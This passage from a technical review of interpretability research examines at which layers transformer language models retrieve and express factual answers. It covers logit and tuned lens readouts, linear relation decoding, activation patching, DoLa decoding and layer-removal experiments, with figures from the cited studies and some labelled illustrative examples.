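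The result is surprising because the vector comes from a prompt about Poland. It can't contain the fact that Beijing is the capital of China. Write x for the state before the update and o for the saved vector. Leaving aside normalization and the attention layers that are still running, the lead of "Beijing" over "Warsaw" after one such update is

(w_Beijing − w_Warsaw) · x + (w_Beijing − w_Warsaw) · o

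The second term is the same for every country. Only the first can make "Beijing" win on one prompt and "Warsaw" on another, so whatever selects the right capital must already be in x. Made-up scores show how this works. Suppose the update adds 4 to the score of every capital and subtracts 2 from the score of every country:

| Token | Poland prompt: before → after | China prompt: before → after |
|---|---|---|
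| Poland | 6 → 4 | 1 → −1 |
| Warsaw | 4 → 8 | 1 → 5 |
| China | 1 → −1 | 6 → 4 |
| Beijing | 1 → 5 | 4 → 8 |

On the Poland prompt, "Warsaw" already ranks above "Beijing" before the update, although "Poland" ranks highest overall. Ranking the whole vocabulary would therefore place the answer's first appearance at the update, while comparing "Warsaw" only with other capitals would place it earlier. This may partly explain why Rana's method, which chooses among a small set of answers, finds relatively early onsets. The early lead doesn't necessarily mean that the model has looked up the capital, because a state that represents only "Poland" may score "Warsaw" above "Beijing" through associations in the unembedding itself.

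The transplant made the right capital the top prediction for only 21.3% of countries, though the capital's typical rank improved from about 10th to 3rd. For 37% of countries the vector had no real effect, and sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Changing a word to its capitalized form worked 53.5% of the time, and changing a verb to its past tense worked 7.8% of the time. In GPT-J only the capitalization vector worked well. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that such arithmetic works only in the part of the state that encodes meaning, since much of the rest encodes things like spelling. This may be one reason adding a vector to the whole state often fails.

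These results seem to conflict with those of Geva and colleagues, in which attention usually delivers the answer itself. The type of fact may explain the difference. Merullo and colleagues found their mechanism only in one-to-one relations, such as countries and capitals, and not in relations where several subjects can share an answer. Many of Geva and colleagues' prompts involve shared answers, such as a person's native language. Both mechanisms could also operate on the same prompt, and Merullo and colleagues leave open how the two interact.

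### From the subject's state to the answer

If the subject's state contains the answer in some form before attention extracts it, a simple reader made for that form should find it there. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, built such a reader for each of 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J. Take a prompt that asks which instrument a musician plays, and let F be the function that the rest of the model applies to the subject's state s, taken at a middle layer, to produce the final state from which it predicts the instrument. They approximate it with an affine map:

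F(s) ≈ β W s + b

W is the derivative of F with respect to s, averaged over eight examples of the relation, and b is the average of F(s) − W s over the same examples. The factor β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for W underestimating how strongly the output responds to s. Applying the unembedding to the result gives a predicted word. The reader resembles the Jacobian lens, but it maps from the subject position to the final position.

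The maps matched the model's own prediction for more than 60% of subjects in almost half of the relations. For capital cities the rate was 84–87%, depending on the prompt's wording, though each test had only 16 countries. For occupations it was 41–46%. The test covers only facts the model gets right and only the first token of each answer.

W is computed from the later layers' derivatives, so the map could be performing the lookup that those layers normally do. The same worry applies to the tuned lens. In one control, Hernandez and colleagues built the maps from the subject's embedding instead of a middle state, and the results matched the model's poorly. The early layers must therefore add something that makes the answer easier to extract, whether or not they add the answer itself. The maps also worked about as well on states from prompts that contained only the subject's name, with no question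 about an instrument or a capital. GPT-J seems to prepare facts about a subject before the prompt requires them.

Hernandez and colleagues inverted the maps to test whether the model uses the information the maps extract. They calculated how GPT-J's hidden state for Miles Davis would have to change for the map to give "guitar" instead of "trumpet", then made that change during a run. GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". For capitals, this method succeeded in 92–94% of cases.

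Linear maps fail for some relations. GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answer more than 6% of the time, at any layer. Most of the worst failures are relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at one layer, so it may use a more complicated process that runs over several layers. For facts like these, a linear reader's failure at the subject position is poor evidence that the model hasn't begun to retrieve the answer.

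Even where a map works, it works only over a range of layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the sport an athlete plays is readable at the subject position from layer 7 to layer 17, and then the map's agreement with the model drops sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the state switches from describing the athlete to predicting the next word of the prompt. When they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport directly followed the name, the late drop disappeared.

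Readouts at the two positions can also give different answers. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then start the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer on only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. Their maps, applied at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first on 54% and in the top three on 71%. A readout of only the model's top answer at the final position would give little sign that the fact is available elsewhere.

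### Answers in another language

A readout that tracks only one word can also miss an answer that is already present at the final position. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 models prompts whose answer is a single Chinese word, such as the translation of the French "fleur". They applied the logit lens at every layer and tracked both the Chinese word and its English equivalent, "flower".

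In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, neither word has any noticeable probability in the first 40, where the readout is close to uniform over the vocabulary. The English word dominates from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word takes over only in the last ten layers. A word with the right meaning is therefore readable from about the halfway point, but someone who looks only for the layer where the Chinese word reaches rank 1 would conclude that the answer appears almost 90% of the way through.

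Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers represent a concept that belongs to no language, and that the English word ranks first because its row of the unembedding lies closest to that concept. A bias toward English wouldn't be surprising, since English makes up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text and Chinese 0.13%. They don't think the evidence shows that the model finds the answer in English and then translates it. They measured how closely each state points along the unembedding's rows, relative to how closely the rows point along one another. This figure stays around 20% until about layer 70 and then rises to 30%, so most of a middle state has no bearing on which word the logit lens returns.

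Whether this stage is visible depends on the readout method. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its translators could learn to map an English-like state to the Chinese word, which would hide the English-like stage.

Translating "fleur" isn't recalling a fact about the world. The study's fill-in-the-blank task is closer to recall, since the model has to supply a word such as "ball" from a description of its use, and the languages appear in the same order. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English versions rose together.

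Later work has found a similar sequence for facts. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) compares the rank of the correct answer in the prompt's language with the rank of its English equivalent at each layer. Both ranks are poor in the early layers. They then improve together, until the English word starts to fall while the word in the prompt's language keeps rising. The answer in the prompt's language is therefore already rising during the middle stage, which we would miss if we looked only for the layer where it reaches rank 1. *Lost in Multilinguality* interprets the first improvement as retrieval in a space shared by the languages, followed by a change into the prompt's language.

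*Paths Not Taken* (2025) also finds English answers in the middle layers when the prompt is in another language, and infers that the model may rely on the mechanism it uses for English prompts. Some errors arise because the prompt doesn't activate that mechanism strongly enough, and others because the model has the English answer but fails to translate it. These two failures look the same in a readout that tracks only the requested word.

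### Early attention in newer models

Most of the evidence about the subject position comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated several of the experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, including versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek trained further by distillation from its R1 model. They tested each model on 100 facts that it predicted correctly.

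They first corrupted the subject and restored attention or MLP outputs one layer at a time, as Meng and colleagues had done. In the GPT and Llama models, the strongest effects at the last subject token generally came from early MLPs, although early attention also contributed clearly in GPT-2 Large. In the Qwen models, early attention had a large effect, which in the smaller models was mostly concentrated around a single layer.

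A second experiment gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored a state but kept one component at its corrupted output, choosing for each model the layer where that component's effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect this removed:

| Model | Attention kept corrupted | MLP kept corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
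| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, the MLP matters far more than attention in all four models, including the two based on Qwen. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information blocked in one attention layer can take another route. They set the outputs of five consecutive layers at the subject position to zero and measured how many of the top 50 tokens were still related to the subject, using a version of the attributes rate that also accepts words of similar meaning. Removing early attention caused a large drop in most Qwen models. They conclude from this and the restoration results that early attention contributes more to recall in Qwen than early MLPs do.

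That conclusion is less secure than the finding that the families differ. Setting five layers to zero also removes any part of their output that is the same for every subject but that later layers depend on. Replacing each output with its average over many subjects would be a fairer test. The results also don't divide neatly by family. Llama-3.2-3B depends on early attention in the zeroing experiment, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model depends on both components, and its 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gives inconsistent results.

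Choe and colleagues tested whether the early attention layers in Qwen only assemble names from several tokens, leaving the retrieval to MLPs. They used subjects that are a single token, and the difference between the families remained. They also compared the models' MLP width, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary, and none of these explained it.

The early layers at the last subject token therefore matter in most of the newer models too, but a different component may be responsible. The study doesn't test the later step, in which attention extracts an answer for the final position. Bau Lab's blocking experiment provides evidence about that step, with similar results at every model size it covered.

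In every model in the single-token test, part of the causal effect moved from the subject to the word immediately after it. In a short prompt like "The capital of France is", that word is "is", the final word, so some of the recall may take place at the final position, where the lenses can read it.

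## Answers that become readable and are then changed or not given

When a correct answer reaches rank 1 two-thirds of the way through a model, the remaining layers still add to the hidden state. They often keep the answer in first place, but they can also lower its probability or move another word ahead of it. On other prompts, the correct answer is distinguishable from competing answers in the middle layers but is not the top prediction at the output.

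### When the ranking settles

A prediction has saturated once the top token in the readout stops changing. The saturation layer is therefore the stable depth, at rank 1, of the token the model outputs, whether or not that token is correct. On Merullo and colleagues' Poland prompt, "Warsaw" saturates at layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium, with four layers left.

Lioubashevski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Looking Beyond the Top-1* that a transformer's top-ranked tokens settle in order, with first place decided before second and second before third. *The Hard Decision Layer* reports a less orderly result in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. On math word problems, the model's top token settled at around layer 25, but the other leading tokens showed no clear pattern.

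Late changes may be a sign of error. He, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Factoscope*, asked a model who directed *The Shining*. The first token of its answer, "Stanley", climbed to a high rank after layer 22. For outputs that weren't factual, the rank was still fluctuating after layer 35. A classifier given such ranks and three other kinds of internal measurement separated factual from non-factual outputs with over 96% accuracy on the paper's own dataset. That accuracy can't be attributed to the ranks alone. The non-factual outputs also include replies such as "a man who has been in the film industry for a long time", so the classifier could do well partly by detecting whether the model is about to give a name.

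### A decision layer in multiple-choice questions

*The Hard Decision Layer* looks for a single layer at which a model settles on an option. Let r_l be the average rank, among the four option letters, of the letter that the model finally chooses. The hard decision layer is where this rank improves most:

decision layer = the l that maximizes r_(l−1) − r_l

(The paper's own formula has the two terms reversed, but its text and results describe the largest fall.) The study covers four instruction-tuned models and four sets of questions, with 100 questions from each set. These are the results for QASC, a set of science questions that require combining facts:

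| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy after it | Accuracy at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 (56%) | 28% | 59% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 (63%) | 38% | 56% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 (69%) | 31% | 70% | 72% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 (80%) | 27% | 51% | 67% |

Every set of rankings has a largest fall somewhere, so finding a decision layer is weaker evidence than finding nearly the same one each time. Mistral and Qwen had the same decision layer on all four question sets, and Llama and Granite had a different one only on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Accuracy also jumps at the decision layer, from close to the 25% expected by chance. Changing the number of options did not move the layer, and fine-tuning moved it only for Llama on SuperGPQA, from 23 to 18.

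The term "decision" fits Qwen better than the other models. Llama and Granite gain another 15 or 16 points on QASC after their supposed decision layer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, Llama's final answer has an average rank of 1.97 at its decision layer. Even if that answer ranked last whenever it wasn't first, another option must have been ahead of it on at least 32% of the questions.

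The layer also seems to be more about choosing letters than recalling facts. The model may already have "Canberra" in readable form before this layer without having connected it to "B", in which case a ranking of the four letters would still look random. *The Hard Decision Layer* similarly notes that if the layer stored facts, its position should change from one subject to another. The paper also suggests that larger models decide earlier, but it tests only one model from each of four families, so the effects of size and family can't be separated.

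### Late layers that weaken or overturn an answer

An answer can keep its rank while losing most of its probability. Lv and colleagues repeated Merullo and colleagues' measurement in GPT-2 small, but plotted probabilities instead of ranks. The probabilities of both the country and the capital dropped sharply at the end of the network. Adding solved examples to the prompt made the drop smaller but didn't remove it. Lv and colleagues report the same effect in larger GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B.

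Lv and colleagues trace the drop in the correct answer's probability to two parts of the last layer. Most of its attention heads attend to the first token of the prompt and add vectors that promote common tokens, such as "and", "a" and the period. The MLP then moves the state toward an average of the unembedding rows, weighted by how often each token occurs in the training text. When they counteracted both effects, the probability of the correct capital in GPT-2 small rose from 5.53% to 25.93%.

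They call this an anti-overconfidence mechanism. During training, a model's loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 6.9 if p is 0.001 and 3.0 if p is 0.05. A model that spreads some probability over common words therefore avoids its largest losses.

Part of the drop may occur because the model is predicting the text well. After "As we all know, the capital of France is", a writer could well continue with "a" or "not", and without solved examples the model tends to produce such words. Lowering the probability of "Paris" then improves the prediction, even if the model has stored the fact firmly. This would also explain why the drop is smaller when solved examples show that a capital should come next. In Haviv and colleagues' study, where only one word completes each idiom, the correct word's probability kept rising until the output.

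Later layers can also replace a correct answer. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) studies prompts whose worked examples are false. According to He and colleagues, it finds that the model begins to process correct and incorrect examples differently in the middle to late layers, and that disabling key layers makes the answers more accurate. The late layers may be imitating the mistakes in the examples, as such prompts call for.

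Without false examples, the evidence for this kind of reversal is weaker. Llama's accuracy on 100 SuperGPQA questions fell from 41% after the decision layer to 32% at the output, but no other model lost more than one point on any of the four sets. Balogh's figures for GPT-2 small also include correct words that ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the output, though some of them may have ranked first by chance.

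### Failures of retrieval and failures of extraction

When a model answers wrongly, the readout usually doesn't show the correct answer at any earlier layer, so something must have gone wrong before the answer could become readable. In Geva and colleagues' account, the MLPs may have failed to add the answer to the subject's state, or attention may have failed to extract it from what the MLPs added. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) try to separate these two cases, which they call enrichment and extraction failures.

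They collected about 80,000 prompts from ParaRel, a set of facts phrased as sentences to complete. At the last token of the subject, they applied the logit lens to each MLP's output and recorded the answer's best rank across all layers. If that rank was in the top 1% of the vocabulary, they counted the retrieval as successful and attributed the error to extraction.

| Model | Prompts answered correctly | Errors from retrieval | Errors from extraction |
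|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (instruction-tuned) | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The last column probably overstates how often these models had retrieved the answer. The top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, enough for most country names, so MLPs that supply only general associations with Europe could raise the right country into that group. The answer also only has to reach the top 1% in one of the 32 layers. If its rank were random and independent from layer to layer, it would reach the top 1% at least once in 1 − 0.99³² = 28% of cases.

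The method can also make the opposite mistake and miss a contribution that an MLP does make. In GPT-2 small, adding one MLP's output to the state puts the capital ahead of the country. When Lv and colleagues decoded that output by itself, both words had a probability of zero. The output vector is almost at right angles to the unembedding rows for both words. Such misses may be more common in some models than in others, so the contrast between GPT-J and the other two models isn't necessarily a difference in the facts they store.

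Yu and colleagues also looked for causal evidence. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, kept the cases where this shifted the model's preference from its wrong answer toward the right one, and swapped single states between the original and noisy runs. The most influential states came mainly from low-layer MLPs at the subject for retrieval failures, and from upper-layer attention at the final position for extraction failures. This supports a real difference between the two groups, but the test compares only two candidate answers and doesn't show that the right one would have ranked first in the full vocabulary.

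Noise also made models prefer the right answer more often in extraction failures (55% of trials) than in retrieval failures (14%). Subjects in extraction failures had stronger associations with both answers, though in both groups the association with the wrong answer was stronger. Yu and colleagues add that models are less certain when retrieval fails, but in their table the average entropy, which rises with uncertainty, is lower for retrieval failures (4.54) than for extraction failures (4.76).

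### Readable answers that the model doesn't give

Ruscio and Thompson use a stricter test, which requires the right answer to rank above its decoys, not just in the top 1% of the vocabulary. They read the state at the final position, so their test would miss an answer that attention never moved there from the subject.

Eight models each answered 500 questions from PopQA. A question counts as a failure if the first token of the expected answer doesn't have the highest output logit, ignoring punctuation and other tokens with no letters or digits. The table shows the share of failures in which each reader could read the right answer in the middle layers. The control is the probe trained on random labels.

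| Model | Failures | All three readers | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 358 | 13.4% | 42.5% | 36.0% | 30.2% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 423 | 10.4% | 38.5% | 27.2% | 28.1% | 13.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 383 | 14.9% | 41.5% | 41.8% | 27.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 399 | 12.8% | 39.3% | 37.3% | 27.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 409 | 9.8% | 33.3% | 23.2% | 30.8% | 11.2% |
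| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 426 | 10.8% | 37.8% | 25.6% | 30.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 403 | 12.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 29.3% | 14.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 369 | 16.0% | 41.7% | 38.5% | 30.6% | 10.0% |

Only 10–16% of failures are readable under all three readers, but this is three to four times the rate expected if the readers were independent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the actual rate is 13.4%, while independence would give 0.360 × 0.425 × 0.302 = 4.6%. The readers therefore detect some of the same information, although it could be a clue such as the nationality of a name instead of the answer itself.

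Only the probe was compared with a control, and its rate was 14–21 percentage points higher than the control's. We can't tell how much of the lenses' higher rates would remain after a similar check. Both lenses may rank the right answer above its decoys just because it's a more common word.

Some of the failures aren't really errors, because the model's top token began another accepted name for the answer.

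### The selection margin

To explain why a readable answer loses, Ruscio and Thompson measure how far behind it is at the output. The selection margin is

M = z_a − z_b

where z_a is the logit of the answer's first token and z_b is that of its strongest rival. The model selects the answer if M is positive.

A token's logit is the length of its unembedding row multiplied by the state's projection onto the row's direction. Ruscio and Thompson call this projection the token's support. Suppose the right answer is "Warsaw" and the model outputs "Kraków". If "Warsaw" has a row of length 2 and a support of 5, its logit is 10. If "Kraków" has a logit of 14, the margin (the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's) is −4.

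They then changed the final state so that the answer's support equaled a target T, the median among questions that the model answered correctly. Writing π for the original support, the margin becomes

M + (T − π) · (length of the answer's row − c)

where c is how much the rival's logit rises for each unit of support added to the answer. It usually isn't zero, because the rows for two Polish cities are likely to point in somewhat similar directions.

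This edit moved the right token to first place in 83.0–92.2% of failures. A random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%, and setting only the rival's support to a typical level did so in 2.6–7.6%. In five base models of the newer Qwen3 family, the first edit's success rate ranged from 47.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 85.4% at 14 billion.

The edit tests whether typical support would have been enough for the right answer to beat its rival. The resulting rates don't show that the models almost gave the right answer, because the experimenter has to know the answer to make the edit, and raising a wrong answer's support to the same level would presumably make it win quite often too.

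### Why readable failures were no easier to repair

Ruscio and Thompson paired each failure that was readable under the logit lens with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. The edit repaired the readable failure less often in all eight models, by 6.8–16.3 percentage points, although the uncertainty interval excluded zero in only five. It should have repaired readable failures more often if the model had nearly given those answers. Ruscio and Thompson call these comparisons provisional because they matched records by the text of the question, and some questions repeat. In the Qwen3 models, where they used unique identifiers, the edit again repaired readable failures less often, by 7.9–30.8 points.

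The formula for the new margin suggests why. In the Qwen3 models, readable answers had more support to begin with than unreadable ones at a similar margin. Raising both to the same target therefore gives the readable answer a smaller push. In this made-up example, T is 8 and c is 1.2:

| Failure | Support before | "Warsaw" before → after | "Kraków" before → after | Margin before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
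| Readable | 5 | 10 → 16 | 14 → 17.6 | −4 → −1.6 |
| Unreadable | 2 | 4 → 16 | 8 → 15.2 | −4 → 0.8 |

Both answers start four logits behind, but the edit adds 3 units of support to the first and 6 to the second. Once the margins match, the outcome against the original rival depends only on the size of the edit and the unembedding rows of the answer and that rival. What was readable in the middle layers can't affect the outcome in any other way, so the comparison is a poor test of whether a readable answer is closer to being given. A better test would be to edit a middle layer and let the later layers respond.

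Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether wrong tokens outrank right ones because they are common words. They averaged the final states of all 500 questions and decoded the result to see which tokens the model tends to output regardless of the question. In 66.9–82.1% of failures, the wrong token had a higher logit than the right one in this average, and the average's logits correlated with word frequency. However, removing the direction associated with frequency from the final state repaired only 1.7–5.4% of failures, because the right answer usually still lacked enough support.

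### Moving a state between phrasings

Sometimes a model answers a question correctly when the prompt uses "Question:" and "Answer:" but not when it uses "Q:" and "A:". Such pairs let Ruscio and Thompson compare success and failure on the same fact. They found 18–45 pairs per model and copied activations at the final position from the successful prompt into the failing one. As a control, they copied them from a successful prompt about a different question. The table gives the range across models in how often the right token then ranked first:

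| What they copied | From the same question | From a different question |
|---|---|---|
| State entering the last quarter of the layers | 55.6–88.9% | 0–12.0% |
| MLP outputs in the last quarter | 50.0–90.0% | 0–9.7% |
| Attention outputs in the last quarter | 24.4–64.0% | 0–35.5% |

Most of the difference between success and failure on these pairs is thus already present in the model's state three-quarters of the way through its layers. This difference is specific to the question, since a state from another question rarely helps. But in Llama-3.2-3B, late attention outputs from a different question worked exactly as often as those from the same question, so they must have helped in a way that didn't involve the fact.

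The results don't show where the support comes from. Copying outputs from a middle band of layers worked in 38.9–74.2% of cases, about as often as copying the late MLPs in several models. By the last quarter of the layers, the successful run's state may also contain the answer, so the transfer would just copy it across. A successful prompt about a different person with the same birthplace would be a useful additional control.

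Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether the part of the state that the logit lens reads affects the output. In 60 readable failures per model, they removed the state's component along the lens's direction for the right answer, at the layer where the lens gave that answer its highest score. This lowered the final margin by 1.4–3.5 logits, while removing an equally large component along a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. They consider this result provisional too.

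The drop shows that the readable component survives to the output, but not that any later layer uses it. Each layer adds to the running sum, so a component removed partway through is also missing at the end unless a later layer restores it. Removing a random direction would hardly affect the margin in any case, because it has little overlap with the answer's row. Testing whether later layers respond to the component would require subtracting the direct effect of its removal on the margin.

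### From the first token to the full answer

All of these repairs concern the first token. When Ruscio and Thompson applied the support edit while the model was generating its reply, the right first token appeared in 82.7–92.5% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5–38.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 84.6% and 38.0%, so at most 45% of the repaired first tokens led to a correct answer. When the same model produced the right first token without the edit, 87% of its answers were correct.

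The edit applies to only one generation step, and the model chooses every later token without it. If the answer is "John Steinbeck" and the edit produces "John", the model still has to produce "Steinbeck". A model that produces "John" without the edit has often retrieved enough to continue, but one that needed the edit may have retrieved little more than a common first name.

### Contrasting early and late layers

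If correct answers gained on wrong ones as the layers progressed, one could use the trend to improve a model's replies. DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", is a method by Chuang and colleagues (2024) that tries to do this. It decodes the candidate early layers with the logit lens and picks the one, P, whose probabilities differ most from those at the output, L. It then scores each token v by

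score(v) = log( q_L(v) / q_P(v) )

where q_L and q_P are the token's probabilities at the two layers. Tokens whose output probability is below a set fraction of the highest one are excluded, since otherwise a very unlikely word could win by rising from almost nothing.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and at the output it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.45 and "Canberra" 0.40. If the early layer gave them 0.30 and 0.05, the probability of "Sydney" has grown by a factor of 1.5 and that of "Canberra" by a factor of 8, so DoLa outputs "Canberra". But if the early layer gave both 0.001, the factors are 450 and 400, and DoLa still outputs "Sydney".

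*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) reports the second pattern. It plots the average probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions at each layer. Both stay low and then begin to rise sharply at the same layer, so an early readout has little to contribute. These are averages, so individual questions could still show the difference that DoLa needs.

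DoLa's results were also weak outside the first Llama family, the only one Chuang and colleagues had used. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA questions with a single correct option, DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in the original Llama-7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia-6.9B. It made no difference in five models and lowered accuracy in the other three, by as much as five points in Qwen2-72B. These figures use the best settings for each model, so they probably overstate how well the method works.

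Some of DoLa's published gain came from how answers were scored. DoLa's scores aren't log-probabilities until they are normalized, and summing them over a whole answer without normalizing can favor answers of a certain length. On a TruthfulQA measure that allows several correct options, Llama-7B's published score rose from 0.41 to 0.64 with DoLa. Da Silva and colleagues normalized the scores and got 0.52.

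Yu and colleagues compared DoLa with other error-correction methods and found that it did worse on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, than on TruthfulQA. On Natural Questions, it correctly answered 17–27% of reworded questions that the models had previously missed, and kept only 67–72% of the answers they had got right. The researchers attribute many of those errors to missing knowledge about the subject. DoLa can't help much with these because it only chooses among words that are already fairly likely at the output.

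## What interventions show about how deep recall must go

Suppose the logit lens first ranks "Paris" at the top after layer 20 of a 32-layer model. This is good evidence that 20 layers are enough to recall the capital of France, but not that the model needs that many.

The logit lens uses the model's own final normalization and unembedding, so its readout at layer 20 is the exact output of a shorter model that stops there. If "Paris" ranks first, 20 layers are enough to answer this prompt in this model, although they may have produced "Paris" by word association instead of recalling the fact. A correct tuned-lens readout shows only that 20 layers plus a trained affine map are enough. The map may itself turn the country into the capital, as the swap matrix could in the two-dimensional example.

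Neither lens shows that recall would fail with fewer layers. If a lens gives a wrong word at layer 19, another lens might still get the answer from the same state. Some of the 20 layers may also contribute nothing to the answer. If the model could skip layers 6 to 10 and still rank "Paris" first after layer 20, 15 layers would be enough. A readout can't show this, because it comes from a run that used every layer. To find out, researchers have to stop the model early, remove layers or change its states.

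### Stopping without knowing the answer

The average depth at which correct answers first appear is a poor guide to where a model could stop early. In the ten-layer example with prompts A to E, the four correct answers that reach rank 1 first do so at layer 7.5 on average. Yet a model that always stopped after layer 8 would answer only prompt A correctly, while the full model gets four of the five right. At layer 8, B's correct answer has temporarily lost first place, C's and D's have not yet reached it, and E's never does.

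Stopping each prompt at the layer where its answer first appears would get all four right, but only someone who already knows the answers can do that. In Balogh's data for GPT-2 small, someone with that knowledge who always stopped at the right layer would score almost eight points higher than the full model.

A usable rule can't depend on the correct answer. It might stop every prompt at the same layer, or stop once the top token's probability passes a threshold, or once the top token has stayed the same for several layers. The last rule is risky with the tuned lens because it could easily stop too early, on a common token such as "the". Gupta and colleagues found that at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% at the output. They also found that almost 80% of these early predictions later changed.

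Gupta and colleagues' match rates for facts cover only prompts that the full model answers correctly, so a layer's rate for the first token is also the accuracy of stopping at that layer on those prompts. But the researchers needed to know the answers to select the prompts. For later tokens, the rates also depend on a correct start to the answer, which a model that stops early would have to produce itself.

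The multiple-choice results in *The Hard Decision Layer* are closer to a usable test, because they include questions the model gets wrong. On the QASC science questions, stopping right after the decision layer would lower accuracy by two points in Qwen3-4B and fifteen in Llama-3.1-8B. But the test ranks only four letters, so these figures don't show how often either model could produce the answer itself.

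An early exit can score higher than the full model by avoiding a formatting problem. On their hardest family stories, Curth and colleagues found that Phi-4-Reasoning answered correctly up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% of the time at the output, where its top token was often a blank line to fill in. They suspect that the prompt format didn't match the model's training.

### Removing a block of layers

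Stopping early discards every later layer, including those that convert the state into a form the unembedding can use. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, instead removed a block of layers and connected the layer before it directly to the layer after it. To choose a block of n layers, they compared the state x_l entering the block with the state x_(l+n) leaving it:

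distance = (1/π) · arccos( x_l · x_(l+n) / (|x_l| · |x_(l+n)|) )

They measured this at the last token of many texts and removed the block with the smallest average distance, assuming that a block matters little if it barely changes the state's direction. The smallest distances were usually among the deeper layers, but blocks that included the last layer had some of the largest. They then briefly fine-tuned the model on ordinary web text to repair the mismatch, which they call healing.

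Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, then fell sharply to the 25% expected by chance. The fall came after they had removed about 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing improved accuracy only modestly, so new learning during this fine-tuning can't explain most of the result. Scores on grade-school math (GSM8K) and on choosing plausible continuations (HellaSwag) fell with any amount of removal. Gromov and colleagues infer that shallow layers are probably critical for storing and retrieving knowledge, while deeper ones matter for mathematical reasoning and similar computations.

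The result means that roughly half of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers are enough to choose the right letter about as often as the full model does. This is stronger evidence that those layers are enough than an average readout depth would be, because it is based on accuracy over a whole set of questions.

But choosing a letter is easier than producing an answer. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models on invented facts and found that the models could judge whether a stated answer was correct before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. If removing layers does similar damage, a model could keep its MMLU score after losing the ability to state many of the facts it tests.

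In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that which layers a model needs depends on how it is tested. When they scored models by the probabilities assigned to given answers, they could remove most layers with little loss, and only the first few were critical. When the models had to write their answers, the middle and deeper layers became indispensable for reasoning and for keeping long texts coherent. They still conclude that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers.

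The sharp fall in MMLU accuracy is also hard to interpret. In Llama-2-70B it came when Gromov and colleagues had removed 40–50% of the layers, yet the healed model's loss on ordinary text rose only slowly until at least 80% were gone. The removed layers may have held the facts, or they may have connected each answer to its letter, a step that *The Hard Decision Layer* places in the second half of the models it tested. Having the model write the answer instead of choosing a letter would help distinguish these possibilities.

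### Choosing which layers to remove

The contrast between facts and reasoning also depends on how researchers choose the layers. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) shows that a layer can be crucial even if it barely changes the direction of the hidden state, because later layers may amplify a small change. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open model with 32 layers, looks unimportant by cosine similarity, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets.

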